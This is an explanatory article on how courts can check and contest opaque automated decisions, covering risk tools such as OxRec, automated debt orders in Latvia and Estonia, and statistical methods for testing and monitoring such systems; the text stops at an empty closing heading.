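# Checking and Contesting Automated Court Decisions That Cannot Be Explained

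## What is an automated court decision that nobody can explain?

An automated court decision is one that software makes or helps a judge to make. Courts use this software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, predict how a case will end, draft judgments and, in simple debt cases, issue the order. Some of these systems produce results without a usable explanation. The person affected then receives a number or a ruling without knowing how it was reached, and the judge may not know either.

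Two invented cases, both close to real practice, illustrate such decisions. In the first, police arrest a 23-year-old man for burglary. A risk tool puts his chance of reoffending within two years at 55 per cent, which counts as high. The judge reads the score with the rest of the file, without knowing what produced it, and keeps the man in custody until trial. In the second, a company asks a court to make a former customer pay €1,900. The court's software checks the claim and issues the order, and no judge opens the file. The customer says she paid months ago.

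The tool in the burglary case is a decision aid, a system whose output a judge considers before deciding. The order against the customer is a final automated decision, which takes legal effect without a judge deciding the case. Either kind of system is opaque if people cannot follow how it gets from its input to its output. Opacity does not depend on whether the system's output is final.

### Who decides

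Robert Buckland's *AI, Judges and Judgement* describes uses of AI in courts that range from administrative jobs such as assigning cases, through tools that help a judge decide, to a court in which no human decides. Buckland, a British politician who has sat as a part-time judge, places most and perhaps all current uses of AI in judicial decisions in the middle group. Even assigning cases can change the result, because it determines which judge decides.

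*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and Van Domselaar, 2025) treats four European systems as support for judges, not as replacements. Germany's OLGA, the closest of the four to clerical work, sorts cases into categories, extracts basic data about them and finds specific information across thousands of files. ADELE, a pilot for judges in Italy and Bulgaria, analyses case law and can predict the outcome of a case. The Rotterdam district court has run a pilot in which a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) helps judges write criminal verdicts, though the judges remain responsible for the decision.

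The fourth is OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool, which estimates the chance that someone will commit another offence. Its developers built it on data about Swedish prisoners, and Metikoš and Van Domselaar say that Sweden uses it on inmates. The fullest public account of its everyday use is the Dutch Algorithm Register's entry *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*. A probation officer answers 13 multiple-choice questions about the person, compares the resulting score with their own judgement, makes the final risk assessment and writes a report. The suspect or convict, the prosecutor and the judge all receive the report, with the OxRec results in an appendix, and the judge decides the sentence.

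The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security found in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) that the probation organisations in some situations encouraged staff to adopt the result of the OxRec algorithm. An internal podcast told staff that their judgement without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin. The Inspectorate did not study how much the scores changed the officers' advice, or how courts weighed that advice. The term "decision aid" therefore identifies who has the formal power to decide, but not how much the software influences the decision.

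Latvia has gone further by letting its courts decide simple debt cases automatically, with no judge assessing each one. The amendments allowing this took effect on 1 July 2026, according to *Rulings on certain simple debt recovery cases to be automated* (2026), a notice from the Saeima, Latvia's parliament. The debt may not exceed €15,000 and must be supportable by documents such as a contract or an invoice. The debtor gets a warning and has 30 days to respond. A notice by the Latvian Court Administration, *Par automatizācijas procesu saistību piespiedu izpildīšanu brīdinājuma kārtībā*, lists four possible answers: the debtor can admit the whole debt, admit part of it, deny it, or say it has already been paid. The system generates the decision from that answer and applies an electronic seal. The court can correct errors afterwards, on its own initiative or at a party's request.

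The customer with the €1,900 bill would pick "already paid" and attach her proof. Her main risk is missing the warning, because the automated route also covers debtors who could have objected but did not.

This automated decision is final but hardly opaque, because the software follows fixed rules that anyone can read. The task it took over was already close to a checklist. In a January 2024 decision included in its collection *Enforcement of Obligations according to warning procedures*, the Supreme Court of Latvia held that a judge in this procedure need only check the formal requirements and need not do what adjudication normally involves.

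The best-known story about a court run by software comes from Estonia, and it is wrong. In March 2019 the magazine Wired reported that the Estonian justice ministry wanted a "robot judge" for small claims. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated this and said that a human judge could revise the decisions. Legal scholars then cited the story as a sign that machines might soon replace judges; *Explaining and Contesting Judicial Profiling Systems* (Metikoš, 2024) lists several who did. In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the Wired article misleading and denied that there had ever been such a project or even the ambition for one. Buckland's paper, written after the denial, still describes the ministry as exploring robot judges for disputes under €7,000.

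The denial is right about robot judges, but Estonian law already allowed some automation. Under Riigi Teataja's *Code of Civil Procedure*, a court information system has been able since 31 May 2014 to issue payment orders automatically and without a signature, provided that it also checks the legal prerequisites automatically. In its 2022 statement, the ministry said that court officials ran this procedure and that full automation was planned, so the courts had apparently made limited use of the permission by then. The procedure covers claims up to €8,000. A debtor in Estonia can stop it by objecting within 15 days, without giving reasons. The dispute then goes to ordinary proceedings unless the creditor has asked for the case to end at that point.

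Luha's *Procedural statistics for district, administrative and circuit courts in 2025* counts 31,120 such cases that year. ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* reports that judges concluded even this modest procedure does not suit consumer credit claims, after many cases showed lenders ignoring the rules on responsible lending. A check of formal prerequisites is a poor way to detect such violations.

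Of the systems described so far, those that are hard to follow advise a judge, and the only one that decides alone applies rules a clerk could apply. On this evidence, an opaque system that makes the final decision in a disputed case is still hypothetical, although a court could technically build one.

### How the software produces its output

Developers build a statistical risk model from records of people whose later behaviour is known. They look for features associated with reoffending, such as age or earlier convictions, and give each a weight. For a new person, the model adds up the weighted features and converts the sum into a risk score, which is an estimate of the probability that the person will, for example, be rearrested or miss a hearing. In logistic regression, a common method, a sum s becomes the probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), so a sum of −1 gives 27 per cent and a sum of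 −0.8 gives 31 per cent.

The last step turns the probability into a category. OxRec's Dutch version classes a two-year risk of any reoffending as low up to 29 per cent, medium from 30 and high from 50. For violent reoffending, high begins at 30. One minor answer could therefore move the person in the example from low to medium by raising the risk from 27 to 31 per cent. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) points out that choosing such a limit is a value judgement, not an empirical finding. It also found that most risk tools in use rely on old-fashioned statistics of this type. It could identify only one working example of more advanced machine learning, a system at Pennsylvania's parole board.

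A language model splits text into short pieces, which are words or parts of words, and calculates how likely each piece in its vocabulary is to come next. It picks one, usually partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the draft is complete. The calculation runs through a neural network, a long series of arithmetic steps with billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers, first to make the model predict existing text well and then to make it give the kind of answer its developers want. Such a model can turn a case file into something that reads like a judgment. But it has no short list of weights like OxRec's and no single number that stands for "earlier conviction", and a change of wording in the file can change the draft.

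### Why people cannot follow it

Sometimes a decision cannot be explained because a company keeps its formula secret, as the maker of the American risk tool COMPAS largely does. In *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, Chesterman argues that this is not a new problem for the law, because a court can order disclosure. He says the same of systems that are understandable in principle but only to people with the right training, because courts have always called experts to explain such things.

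Technical complexity is a harder problem. When a neural network produces the output, disclosure gives the court billions of numbers, which even an expert may be unable to turn into an explanation that a person can follow. Metikoš and Van Domselaar give some of the reasons: such systems can rely on correlations that make no intuitive sense to people, can treat similar cases very differently, and in some designs keep changing while in use. (Chesterman calls this "natural" opacity and reserves "complex" for systems that a specialist could explain.) One system can be opaque in all these ways at once. A commercial language model used in court may be both secret and complex, and its reader may be someone who couldn't understand even a simple system that was fully disclosed.

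OxRec shows how much damage the reader's lack of expertise can do by itself. The model is public, and the Inspectorate called its workings relatively simple, but the Dutch probation service's software had contained three defects since its introduction in 2018, and they went unnoticed for years. NL Times (2026) reported that, among other errors, the software swapped the formulas for prisoners and suspects. The Inspectorate estimated from computer simulations that a correct version would have put about 21 per cent of cases in a different risk category, usually a higher one. Probation staff had not learned enough about the tool to judge when its results were less trustworthy.

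Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, told NL Times that the errors came from the local software, which the developers had no part in, and also disputed the Inspectorate's criticism that the model relies on old Swedish data. The probation service paused its use of the tool on 12 February 2026. Publishing the formula did not prevent the errors, because somebody still had to compare the software with it, but it did provide a correct version for that comparison. A court that wanted to check a language model in the same way would have no such formula.

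### Explanations and written reasons

People who ask for an explanation of a court's software may want a general explanation or a specific one. A general explanation describes how the system usually processes its inputs, how well it performs, and who tested it and how. A court can provide this before using the software in any case. A specific explanation describes what made the system produce a particular output about a particular person, so a court can provide it only after the system has produced that output.

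ADELE can predict the outcome of a case, but Metikoš and Van Domselaar report that it cannot explain how a particular prediction came about and that its users get only a general description. If ADELE predicts that a claimant will lose, she might learn from this description that the developers tested the system on a different type of dispute, which would be worth raising, but she could not learn whether the prediction in her case depended on the strength of her contract or on an irrelevant phrase in her lawyer's brief.

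Even a specific explanation may be untrue. Explanations of complex systems are often approximations, and an explanation is faithful only if it describes what actually produced the output. One that is plausible but unfaithful could lead the claimant to contest a factor that played no part.

Written reasons are the facts, law and argument that a court gives to support a decision, whether or not they caused it. In the burglary case, the judge might write that the man has two earlier convictions, no fixed address and a high risk score. Those reasons could legally justify custody without explaining how the tool produced the figure of 55 per cent. Even a faithful explanation of the score, such as that his age and convictions contributed most, would not show that the law permits his detention.

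### A reliable system and a correct decision

Reliability is how often a system decides correctly in the kind of cases a court uses it for. For a tool that gives probabilities, part of the test is calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match what then happens. If the tool is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 people it gives a 30 per cent chance of reoffending will reoffend. Reliability and calibration describe many cases, while contesting a decision means demanding that someone review or reverse that one decision because it is wrong.

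The original OxRec study by Fazel (2016) reported that the tool was well calibrated among Swedish prisoners, and that 37 per cent of the people it flagged for violent reoffending within two years went on to reoffend violently. The scores of the other 63 per cent were not necessarily wrong, because someone correctly given a 40 per cent risk may still not reoffend. But a judge who treated each flag as a forecast of violence would have been wrong more often than right, even though the tool was working as intended.

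In the debt case, by contrast, the software's record of accuracy does not refute the customer's evidence. Even if it were right in 999 orders out of 1,000, her bank statement would still show that she had paid.

The Dutch figure of 21 per cent also describes the system as a whole, so a particular person cannot learn from it whether his own score was wrong. To find out, somebody would have to put his 13 answers through the correct formula, which requires no explanation from the faulty software. The result would show only whether the score was right, not whether the judge should have locked him up.

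## How can a court test a system without seeing how it works?

A short test would probably have caught the errors in the Dutch OxRec software. If the errors put 21 per cent of cases in the wrong risk category, a tester who recalculated 20 random cases from the published formula would have had a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong category. A neural network has no such formula, but a tester can still give it cases whose right answers the court already knows and count the mistakes.

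### Errors in the test and errors in use

The share of test cases that a system gets wrong is its empirical risk. Its true risk is the probability that it will get a new case of the same kind wrong. ("Risk" here means an error rate and has nothing to do with risk scores.) If f(X) is the system's result for a file X, and Y is the correct result, then:

- true risk = the probability that f(X) ≠ Y
- empirical risk = the number of test cases in which f(X) ≠ Y, divided by the number of test cases

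Nobody can observe the true risk directly, because it covers cases that have not come in yet. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) write that the empirical risk is a reliable estimate of the true risk when the test set is large enough and its cases come from the same probability distribution as the cases in use. For a court, the second condition means that the test cases must have the same mix of claims, parties and documents as the cases the system will handle.

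*Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, cites a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, that can show how large a sample the court needs. With n independently drawn cases, the probability that the risk in the sample differs from the risk across the whole caseload by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For 1,000 cases and a gap of five percentage points, that probability is at most about 1.3 per cent. The formula does not depend on how the system works, so it applies equally to a checklist and to a network with billions of adjustable numbers. It also does not depend on the size of the caseload, so a court with two million claims a year needs no larger sample than a court with 20,000.

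The guarantee no longer holds if the developer used the test cases to choose the system. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions on the same 100 cases. Each version has a true risk of 10 per cent, and they make their mistakes independently. By luck alone, the best of the 20 will typically make only about five mistakes. If the developer picks that version and reports a 5 per cent error rate, the reported figure is half the true risk. Developers therefore keep some cases apart and, as Grote and colleagues stress, should use them only once, after they have settled on a version. This leaves fewer cases for training.

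### Is a good record reason enough to rely on a system?

Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are effective. Ratti and Zuchowski, in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, discuss a well-known proposal to judge machine learning in medicine the same way. They think the comparison suggests a way of doing research, but does not prove that trials will work as well for software.

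The more general philosophical defence is computational reliabilism. Durán and Formanek set it out for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019), and Durán extends it to machine learning in *Beyond transparency* (2025). According to this theory, a person is justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it, and nobody has to trace how the algorithm did so. An algorithm is reliable if its outputs are true most of the time. Other evidence, such as the bank statement of the customer who has already paid, can still override this justification. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) accordingly describes reliability as a source of "defeasible reasons" for acting on an output.

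Durán thinks a high test score must also be connected to established knowledge in the field and scrutinised by the communities concerned, for instance through debate and replication. Durán's example is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 ID photos to tell convicted or wanted people from people without convictions. It reached an AUC of 0.954. AUC is the probability that a system gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Durán reads the figure as 95 per cent correct classifications, which is a different measure. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the original network had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of photos. But Durán argues that facial features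 alone cannot justify calling anyone a criminal, however well the network sorts the photos.

The philosopher Eamon Duede argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) that opacity is harmless where a system only suggests ideas that people then justify by other means. This is narrower than the view for which Huang and Grote cite Duede, that opacity is irrelevant when a track record establishes reliability. In one of Duede's examples, a network predicted a property of mathematical knots with 78 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. This pointed mathematicians towards a conjecture, which then needed a proof that did not rely on the network. For trusting an output itself, Duede calls opacity "straightforwardly problematic", and names criminal justice among the settings where it is a particular concern.

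In a court, opacity would be harmless in software that finds an overlooked precedent, because the judge can read the precedent, but not in software that produces a risk score or an automatic payment order. Duede accepts that success on unseen cases raises confidence in a system, but thinks it usually does not meet a discipline's standard for justification. An error rate can still help a court decide whether to adopt a system, even if it cannot justify an order against a particular person.

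Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that nobody can plausibly assess a model's reliability by statistics alone. Infinitely many models fit any finite set of data, and they give different predictions for the next case. An error estimate therefore depends on assumptions, and Scorzato argues that people cannot properly examine those assumptions in a model as complex as a neural network. Such a network can also misclassify an image with more than 99 per cent confidence, even when a person could not tell that image from one the network classifies correctly.

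This objection is strong against a developer who tests a system in one place and sells it in another, but weaker against a court that draws a random sample from its own decisions of the past year. Drawing at random ensures that the sample represents that year's cases, however the system works, but not that it represents next year's.

Another objection comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who argues that a single egregious error can destroy a system's claim to reliability even if its error rate barely changes. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) gives a real example. NarxCare, an American system that screens patients for drug misuse, flagged a woman as a drug shopper because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Durán first distinguishes random slips from errors caused by a lasting fault. A random slip leaves the system's claim to reliability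 intact, but a lasting fault means that the grounds for calling the system reliable were inadequate, incorrect or incomplete. Durán wants people to repair those grounds, for example by tracking how reliable the system is in different contexts, so that a serious error need not end all trust in it. The pet prescriptions are a lasting fault because nobody had taken them into account when assessing the system, and every owner of a sick animal could run into the same error. A court that tests a system should therefore record the seriousness and apparent cause of each error, as well as the number of errors.

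Grote and colleagues doubt that computational reliabilism can work in a courtroom. It relies partly on expert acceptance and established standards for using a system, but there is still no agreement on how much weight judges should give to risk scores. The theory may therefore depend on the very standards it is meant to supply. Courts can test a system's results while this dispute continues, though the tests will not settle it.

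### Comparing results with correct answers

The first test can take place before a court uses the system. The tester takes closed cases that the developers have never had, called held-out cases, and removes everything written after the decision. The tester then runs one fixed version of the system on these cases and compares its results with the judges' decisions.

Removing the later text is hard. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) describes a review by Medvedeva and McBride of 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 of them did. Many of the others gave their models the text of the final judgment, which includes the verdict. The models that made real predictions were much less accurate.

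The outcome can also leak into a model's input more subtly, through the wording of the case texts. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), models predicting results in the UK Employment Tribunal outperformed legal experts who had the same case summaries and claim descriptions. But the texts came from published judgments and contained phrases that reflected the outcome. The researchers tested the effect of these phrases in two ways that don't require looking inside the model. They compared the models' performance on texts with and without such phrases, and they removed the phrases to see how much of the performance remained. They also looked inside the models to check whether they gave the phrases a high weight.

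Once the system is in use, the court can test it by having judges decide a random sample of recent cases again. Each judge receives the file exactly as the system received it but must not see the system's result, because it could influence the judge's decision. Someone else then compares the two results. The sample must be random because appeals and complaints come only from people who noticed a problem and had the means to act.

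Testing a decision aid's accuracy is not enough, because even an accurate score may not improve decisions if judges ignore it, or follow it only when it is wrong. Grote and colleagues say that the ideal test of software advising doctors would be a randomised trial. Ratti and Zuchowski describe one with 80,033 women in a breast cancer screening programme. The trial randomly assigned each woman's scans to either two human readers or one reader with an AI system. The first results showed similar rates of cancer detection and a much lower workload with the AI system. A court could likewise decide at random which judges see a risk score in which cases, and then compare the decisions.

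Tools that produce probabilities also need a calibration test, in which the tester groups people with similar scores and compares each group's average score with the share who went on to do what the tool predicted. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few validation studies report calibration. Simpler measures can mislead. If fewer than 5 per cent of people reoffend, a tool that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95 per cent of the time. AUC avoids this problem but can fail to reveal errors in the probabilities themselves. If a fault halved every probability, the AUC would not change, because the tool would still rank people in the same order.

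### A worked example: 400 small claims

Suppose that a system decides 20,000 small claims a year. Judges blindly re-decide 400 of them, drawn at random, and reach a different result in 24. The observed error rate is 24/400, or 6 per cent, if every difference counts as an error by the system. (Judges also disagree with each other, so some of the 24 may not be errors.)

Another sample of 400 would have given a somewhat different figure. The 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard range for an estimated proportion, runs from about 4.1 to 8.8 per cent. If the court repeated the exercise many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate. Across 20,000 claims, the range is roughly 810 to 1,750 wrong decisions a year, with 1,200 as the best single estimate.

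The sample includes 30 claims against people who do not speak the language of the court, and the judges find no errors among them. Even if the true error rate in this group were 10 per cent, a sample of 30 would contain no errors about 4 per cent of the time (0.9^30 = 0.042). By the rule of three, after n cases without an error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for a small p. For 30 cases, the limit is about 10 per cent. If the group makes up the same share of the whole caseload as of the sample, it has 1,500 claims a year, and up to about 150 of them could be wrong.

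To show that the group's error rate is below 1 per cent, the court needs about 300 cases from the group with no errors. If there is one error, it needs about 475. A random sample of all claims would have to include 4,000 cases to contain 300 from this group, so drawing an extra sample from the group itself requires far fewer cases.

The court can correct the 24 errors it found, after checking them, but it does not learn which other decisions are wrong. At the same rate, the 19,600 claims that no judge looked at again contain about 1,180 more errors, and the calculation does not identify any of them. Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl (2023) raise a related problem about reoffending predictions, which they regard as bare statistical evidence, meaning information about a group with no specific link to what this individual will do.

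The total also does not show which side the errors harm. If 22 of the 24 errors favoured the creditor, the system would be seriously biased, but the 6 per cent error rate would not show it. The court has to count the errors favouring each side separately.

### Tests that need no correct answer

A court can detect some faults without deciding what the right result would be. The simplest test is to run the same file several times. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may allow a claim in seven runs and reject it in three. That is a fault whatever the law requires in that case, because chance should not determine the result.

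Durán uses repeated runs to tell random errors from lasting ones. If the same serious error recurs in independent runs, it is unlikely to be due to chance. This test works only if the runs can differ. Software with fixed rules repeats every result, right or wrong, and a developer can make a language model far more consistent by switching off its random choice of words, without making it any more accurate.

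The tester can also change one fact and leave the rest of the file alone. In a debt claim, changing the defendant's name from one common in the majority population to one common in a minority should not affect the result. If it does, the system is using information it should ignore. Moving an objection's arrival date from the day before the deadline to the day after should often change the result. If it doesn't, the system may not be taking the deadline into account.

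If a system's results vary even when the file stays the same, some will change by coincidence when the tester changes a name. If 5 per cent of results change when the tester reruns an identical file, and 6 per cent change when the name is different, the name may have had little or no effect. When testing the effect of a date, the tester has to change it everywhere it appears, including the postmark and the other side's letter, or the test will measure how the system handles a contradictory file. A system can also pass the name test but react to an address or a first language that reveals much the same information, so testers have to vary those too.

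### Failures that a good score can hide

A system may do well in a test because most of the test cases were easy. If a system is right in 98 per cent of undefended claims and 80 per cent of defended ones, it will score about 96 per cent on a test where nine in ten claims are undefended. The same system will be right 89 per cent of the time if the court later uses it where half the claims are defended. Buijsman, in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, argues that an AI system is typically reliable over a substantial local range of inputs but unreliable over all possible ones. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, adds that a comparison between a system and human experts can give different results for the whole population, a local community or a protected group, and that there may be no obvious reason to prefer one of these levels. A court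 should therefore report results for the groups and types of claim that matter, as well as a total.

A system can also rely on an accidental clue. In a well-known experiment, a model that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies was using the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. A small-claims system might similarly learn that claims from one law firm usually succeed, and recognise the firm by its letterhead. It would score well until the firm took on weaker cases. Ratti and Zuchowski say that people usually discover such shortcuts only once the system starts making mistakes. A tester can find them earlier by changing the inputs, for example by swapping letterheads, but only if the tester thinks to check the letterhead.

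An explanation would help most here, because it could suggest which clues to test. It would still need checking, since Grote and colleagues report that leading explanation methods can contradict each other, can be wrong, and can be deliberately manipulated.

Developers train language models on enormous collections of text, often virtually the whole internet, which may include the judgments that a tester later uses. If a model reproduces a result that was in its training text, this shows only that it can memorise. Famous old cases are therefore poor test material, even with the names removed. Grote and colleagues ask whether it is possible to test such a model on unseen data. For courts it often is, because they produce new cases every day. A tester can use files that arrived after the developer finished training the model, or confidential files that were never online.

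### Watching for drift

A test result describes one version of a system and the cases of one period. Performance can decline as the cases change, which is known as drift. Hatherley gives three kinds of cause, using medical examples, and all three can also occur in courts. The data may change, as when a court introduces a new claim form. The people may change, as when a recession brings in debtors who have never missed a payment before. Behaviour may also change, as when lawyers learn which phrases seem to get better results from the system.

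Developers respond by updating the system, but an update can cause new errors. Hatherley cites research in which additional training data sometimes reduced overall accuracy, or made results worse for the group that already had the worst results. Even training on the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model. Identical claims may get different results before and after an update, or in two courts that update their copies separately. The newer version's result is not necessarily better. People who have learned when to trust the old version may also make worse decisions for a while after an update.

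The court can keep a fixed set of old files, run them through each new version, and have judges look at every result that changes. This catches the effects of updates, but the court also has to keep drawing fresh samples to catch the effects of new kinds of cases. If it spreads its 400 re-decisions over the year, it gets about 33 a month, in which a true error rate of 6 per cent produces two errors on average. Chance alone produces four or more errors in about one month in eight, so four errors in a month are only weak evidence that the error rate has risen. In a quarter, with 100 cases, 12 or more errors would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, so they would be a good reason to suspend the system and investigate, though it would have decided about 5,000 claims by then.

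Ratti and Zuchowski point out that a doctor who knows a model diagnoses COVID-19 from loss of smell can predict errors when a new variant stops causing that symptom. Without knowing which symptoms the model uses, the doctor would discover the problem only after the errors appeared. A court with an opaque system has the same problem when the law changes, so it should test the system on cases under the new rule before letting it decide any.

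### Who should test, and what access they need

Huang and Grote place the burden of proof on the developers of a system and the authorities that use it, because ordinary people cannot be expected to have the necessary statistical and technical expertise. Experts do the testing, and the public is entitled to an assurance that they have done it properly. In an earlier submission on algorithms in the justice system, the Royal Statistical Society warned of "dangerously misleading statistical arguments" in the literature and called for expert statistical input (RSS, 2018).

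Developers have to test their own products, but an independent tester should draw the sample of cases that a court uses to decide whether to adopt one. Before the test, the tester should write down what counts as an error and what error rate would be unacceptable. Otherwise it is too easy to find reasons afterwards to dismiss the 24 differences.

Most of these tests do not require the source code or the network's adjustable numbers, so a company can keep them secret and still allow thorough testing. The tester needs to run the exact version that the court uses, as often as necessary and on altered files. Many commercial contracts would have to allow this expressly. The tester also needs the full record of past decisions to draw a random sample from, a history of updates, and enough information about the training data to be sure that it did not contain the test cases.

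Bankova and Dimitrov (2026), in *The Use of Data from Information Systems in Court Proceedings*, also want courts to be able to examine a system's validation, method and training data. They want independent experts either to trace a result back to the input or to offer another interpretation of the same data. Only reinterpreting the data is realistic when the system is opaque. They argue that a party without access to the algorithm or the complete data cannot effectively challenge an expert's conclusions. A customer disputing a €1,900 bill will not pay for 400 re-decisions, so she relies on the court to publish its test results, including the sample sizes and the errors in each group, and to let a defence expert run further tests when a case depends on them.

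## What counts as a correct decision?

In the example of the 400 small claims, an error meant that the system and judges reached different results, which happened 24 times. A tester could instead have checked what happened after each decision, whether it was upheld on appeal, or whether it followed the law. The same decision can pass one of these checks and fail another.

### Later events

The obvious way to judge a risk score is to compare it with what people do next. If a tool gives each of 100 defendants a 10 per cent chance of missing a hearing, the court can later check whether about ten did. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi regard such events as comparatively clear benchmarks, whereas the legal correctness of an opinion or the right amount of damages is hard to measure.

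But a court sees these events only for the people it releases, so nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have returned to court. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it can make a test almost worthless.

Suppose that judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants and detain 300. A tester later runs a risk tool on the old files, and it flags 250 defendants as likely to miss a hearing. The judges had released 50 of those 250, and 15 of the 50 did miss one. The other 200 were in custody, so the tester can't tell from the court's records whether they would have come back to court. If all 250 had been released, the number who missed a hearing could have been anywhere from 15 (6 per cent), if all 200 would have come back, to 215 (86 per cent), if none would have.

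The figure of 30 per cent assumes that the 200 would have behaved like the 50. But the judges may have had good reasons for treating the two groups differently, based on information missing from the tool's data. For example, the 50 may have had relatives in the courtroom who promised to bring them back.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a better method, which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used in a 2018 study of bail in New York. The courts there assigned cases at random to judges, some of whom were more lenient than others. Suppose a strict judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and 70 of them miss a hearing, while a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 similar defendants and 126 miss one. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would have released and 200 more, those 200 account for the 56 additional missed hearings, a rate of 28 per cent. We still don't know how many of the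 100 people the lenient judge detains would have missed a hearing, and Kleinberg's team had to try out several assumptions about such people. The method also requires judges to agree on who is risky and differ only in how much risk they accept, which the Texas evidence below makes doubtful.

Even a recorded outcome may be a poor measure of what the court wants to know. Studies of risk tools usually count a new arrest or conviction as reoffending, but many crimes never reach the police, and the police arrest some innocent people. Suppose that 40 per cent of released people reoffend in each of two districts, and that the police catch half of them in one district and a quarter in the other. The recorded reoffending rates will be 20 and 10 per cent. A tool trained on those records could give people in the first district scores twice as high for the same behaviour, and a calibration test against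 the same records would not reveal the error.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more trust in studies of missed hearings, because missed hearings depend less on how many police officers patrol an area. But missed hearings are a flawed measure too. In one of the Texas cases, the defendant said he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere.

A court with a correct forecast still has to decide what to do about it. New York bail suited Kleinberg's study because the law there required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. A judge passing sentence normally has to consider just punishment and deterrence too, so a two-year sentence isn't necessarily right just because the offender never offends again.

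### Agreement with judges

When no later event can show whether a decision was correct, testers usually compare the system's decisions with those of judges, and the result can depend heavily on which judges they choose. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 22,361 bail hearings between 2020 and early 2025 in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Magistrates there decide whether people accused of the more serious misdemeanours get a personal bond, which requires no payment in advance, or a secured bond, which does. To impose a secured bond, a magistrate needs "clear and convincing" evidence that the defendant may flee or endanger the public. The magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 per cent of the hearings.

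The researchers tried to reproduce the decisions of 21 magistrates with decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is 24 or younger. Very different trees can fit the same decisions about equally well, so for each magistrate they collected every tree that scored within 1 per cent of the best one. They then removed the cases where none of these trees matched the magistrate's decision, about 18 per cent of all cases. In the remaining cases, a tree with at most five questions per case matched 75 to 100 per cent of the decisions, depending on the magistrate, and at least 85 per cent for 17 of the 21.

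Those figures overstate the formulas' accuracy, because the researchers had already removed the cases that fitted worst. For the magistrate they call Judge 4, the best tree was right 66 per cent of the time before the removal. Afterwards, a new tree with more freedom to fit the data reached 92 per cent. A rule that refused everyone would have matched 82.5 per cent of all the decisions, but Judge 4's tree did well on both grants and refusals, so its accuracy did not come only from predicting refusals.

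The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of the removed cases and attributed every one to a mistake on a form, charges in another county that the data did not include, or details that only the magistrate had. In two family assault cases that looked alike in the data, the magistrate granted a personal bond in one and refused it in the other because the violence in the second case was worse. Software given only the recorded data would have no basis for telling the two cases apart.

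Decision trees that modelled one magistrate's decisions often fitted another's badly. Judge 16's trees were wrong in about 6 per cent of Judge 16's own cases, but far more often in those of Judges 1 and 8. Judge 6's trees were typically wrong in about 20 per cent of Judge 6's own cases, and some were wrong in more than half of Judge 15's. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the trees for Judges 4 and 9 gave opposite answers 94 per cent of the time.

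Manchanda and colleagues also compared pairs of similar cases. The results matched in 76 per cent of pairs when the same magistrate decided both cases, but in about 55 per cent when different magistrates did. The researchers call the second figure close to random guessing, which is true only if the pairs contained about as many grants as refusals. With refusals at 82.5 per cent, two decisions picked at random would agree 71 per cent of the time. The gap between 76 and 55 per cent is better evidence that magistrates differ, because both figures come from the same sets of cases. Some of the gap may still reflect differences that the data do not record, and the magistrates' caseloads were not identical.

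A system that copied Judge 4 perfectly could therefore fail a test that treated Judge 9's decisions as correct. A court can allow for this by having two judges blindly re-decide the same files. If the judges differ in 5 per cent of cases, a system that differs from them in 6 per cent agrees with them about as often as they agree with each other. If the judges differ in only 1 per cent, the same system looks much worse.

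Scoring a system by its agreement with judges also rewards it for copying their faults. For 12 of the 21 magistrates, the 15 most useful variables for predicting decisions included whether the defendant was African American. This doesn't prove that those magistrates took race into account, since race may be a proxy for something missing from the data. But a system that reproduced the pattern would score higher for doing so.

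Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects that even if a system accurately predicted what a good judge would decide, its prediction would only be the product of correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. That is a reason not to regard the system as a judge, but it does not make the prediction wrong. A customer who owes nothing would still want the system to decide that correctly.

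### Survival on appeal

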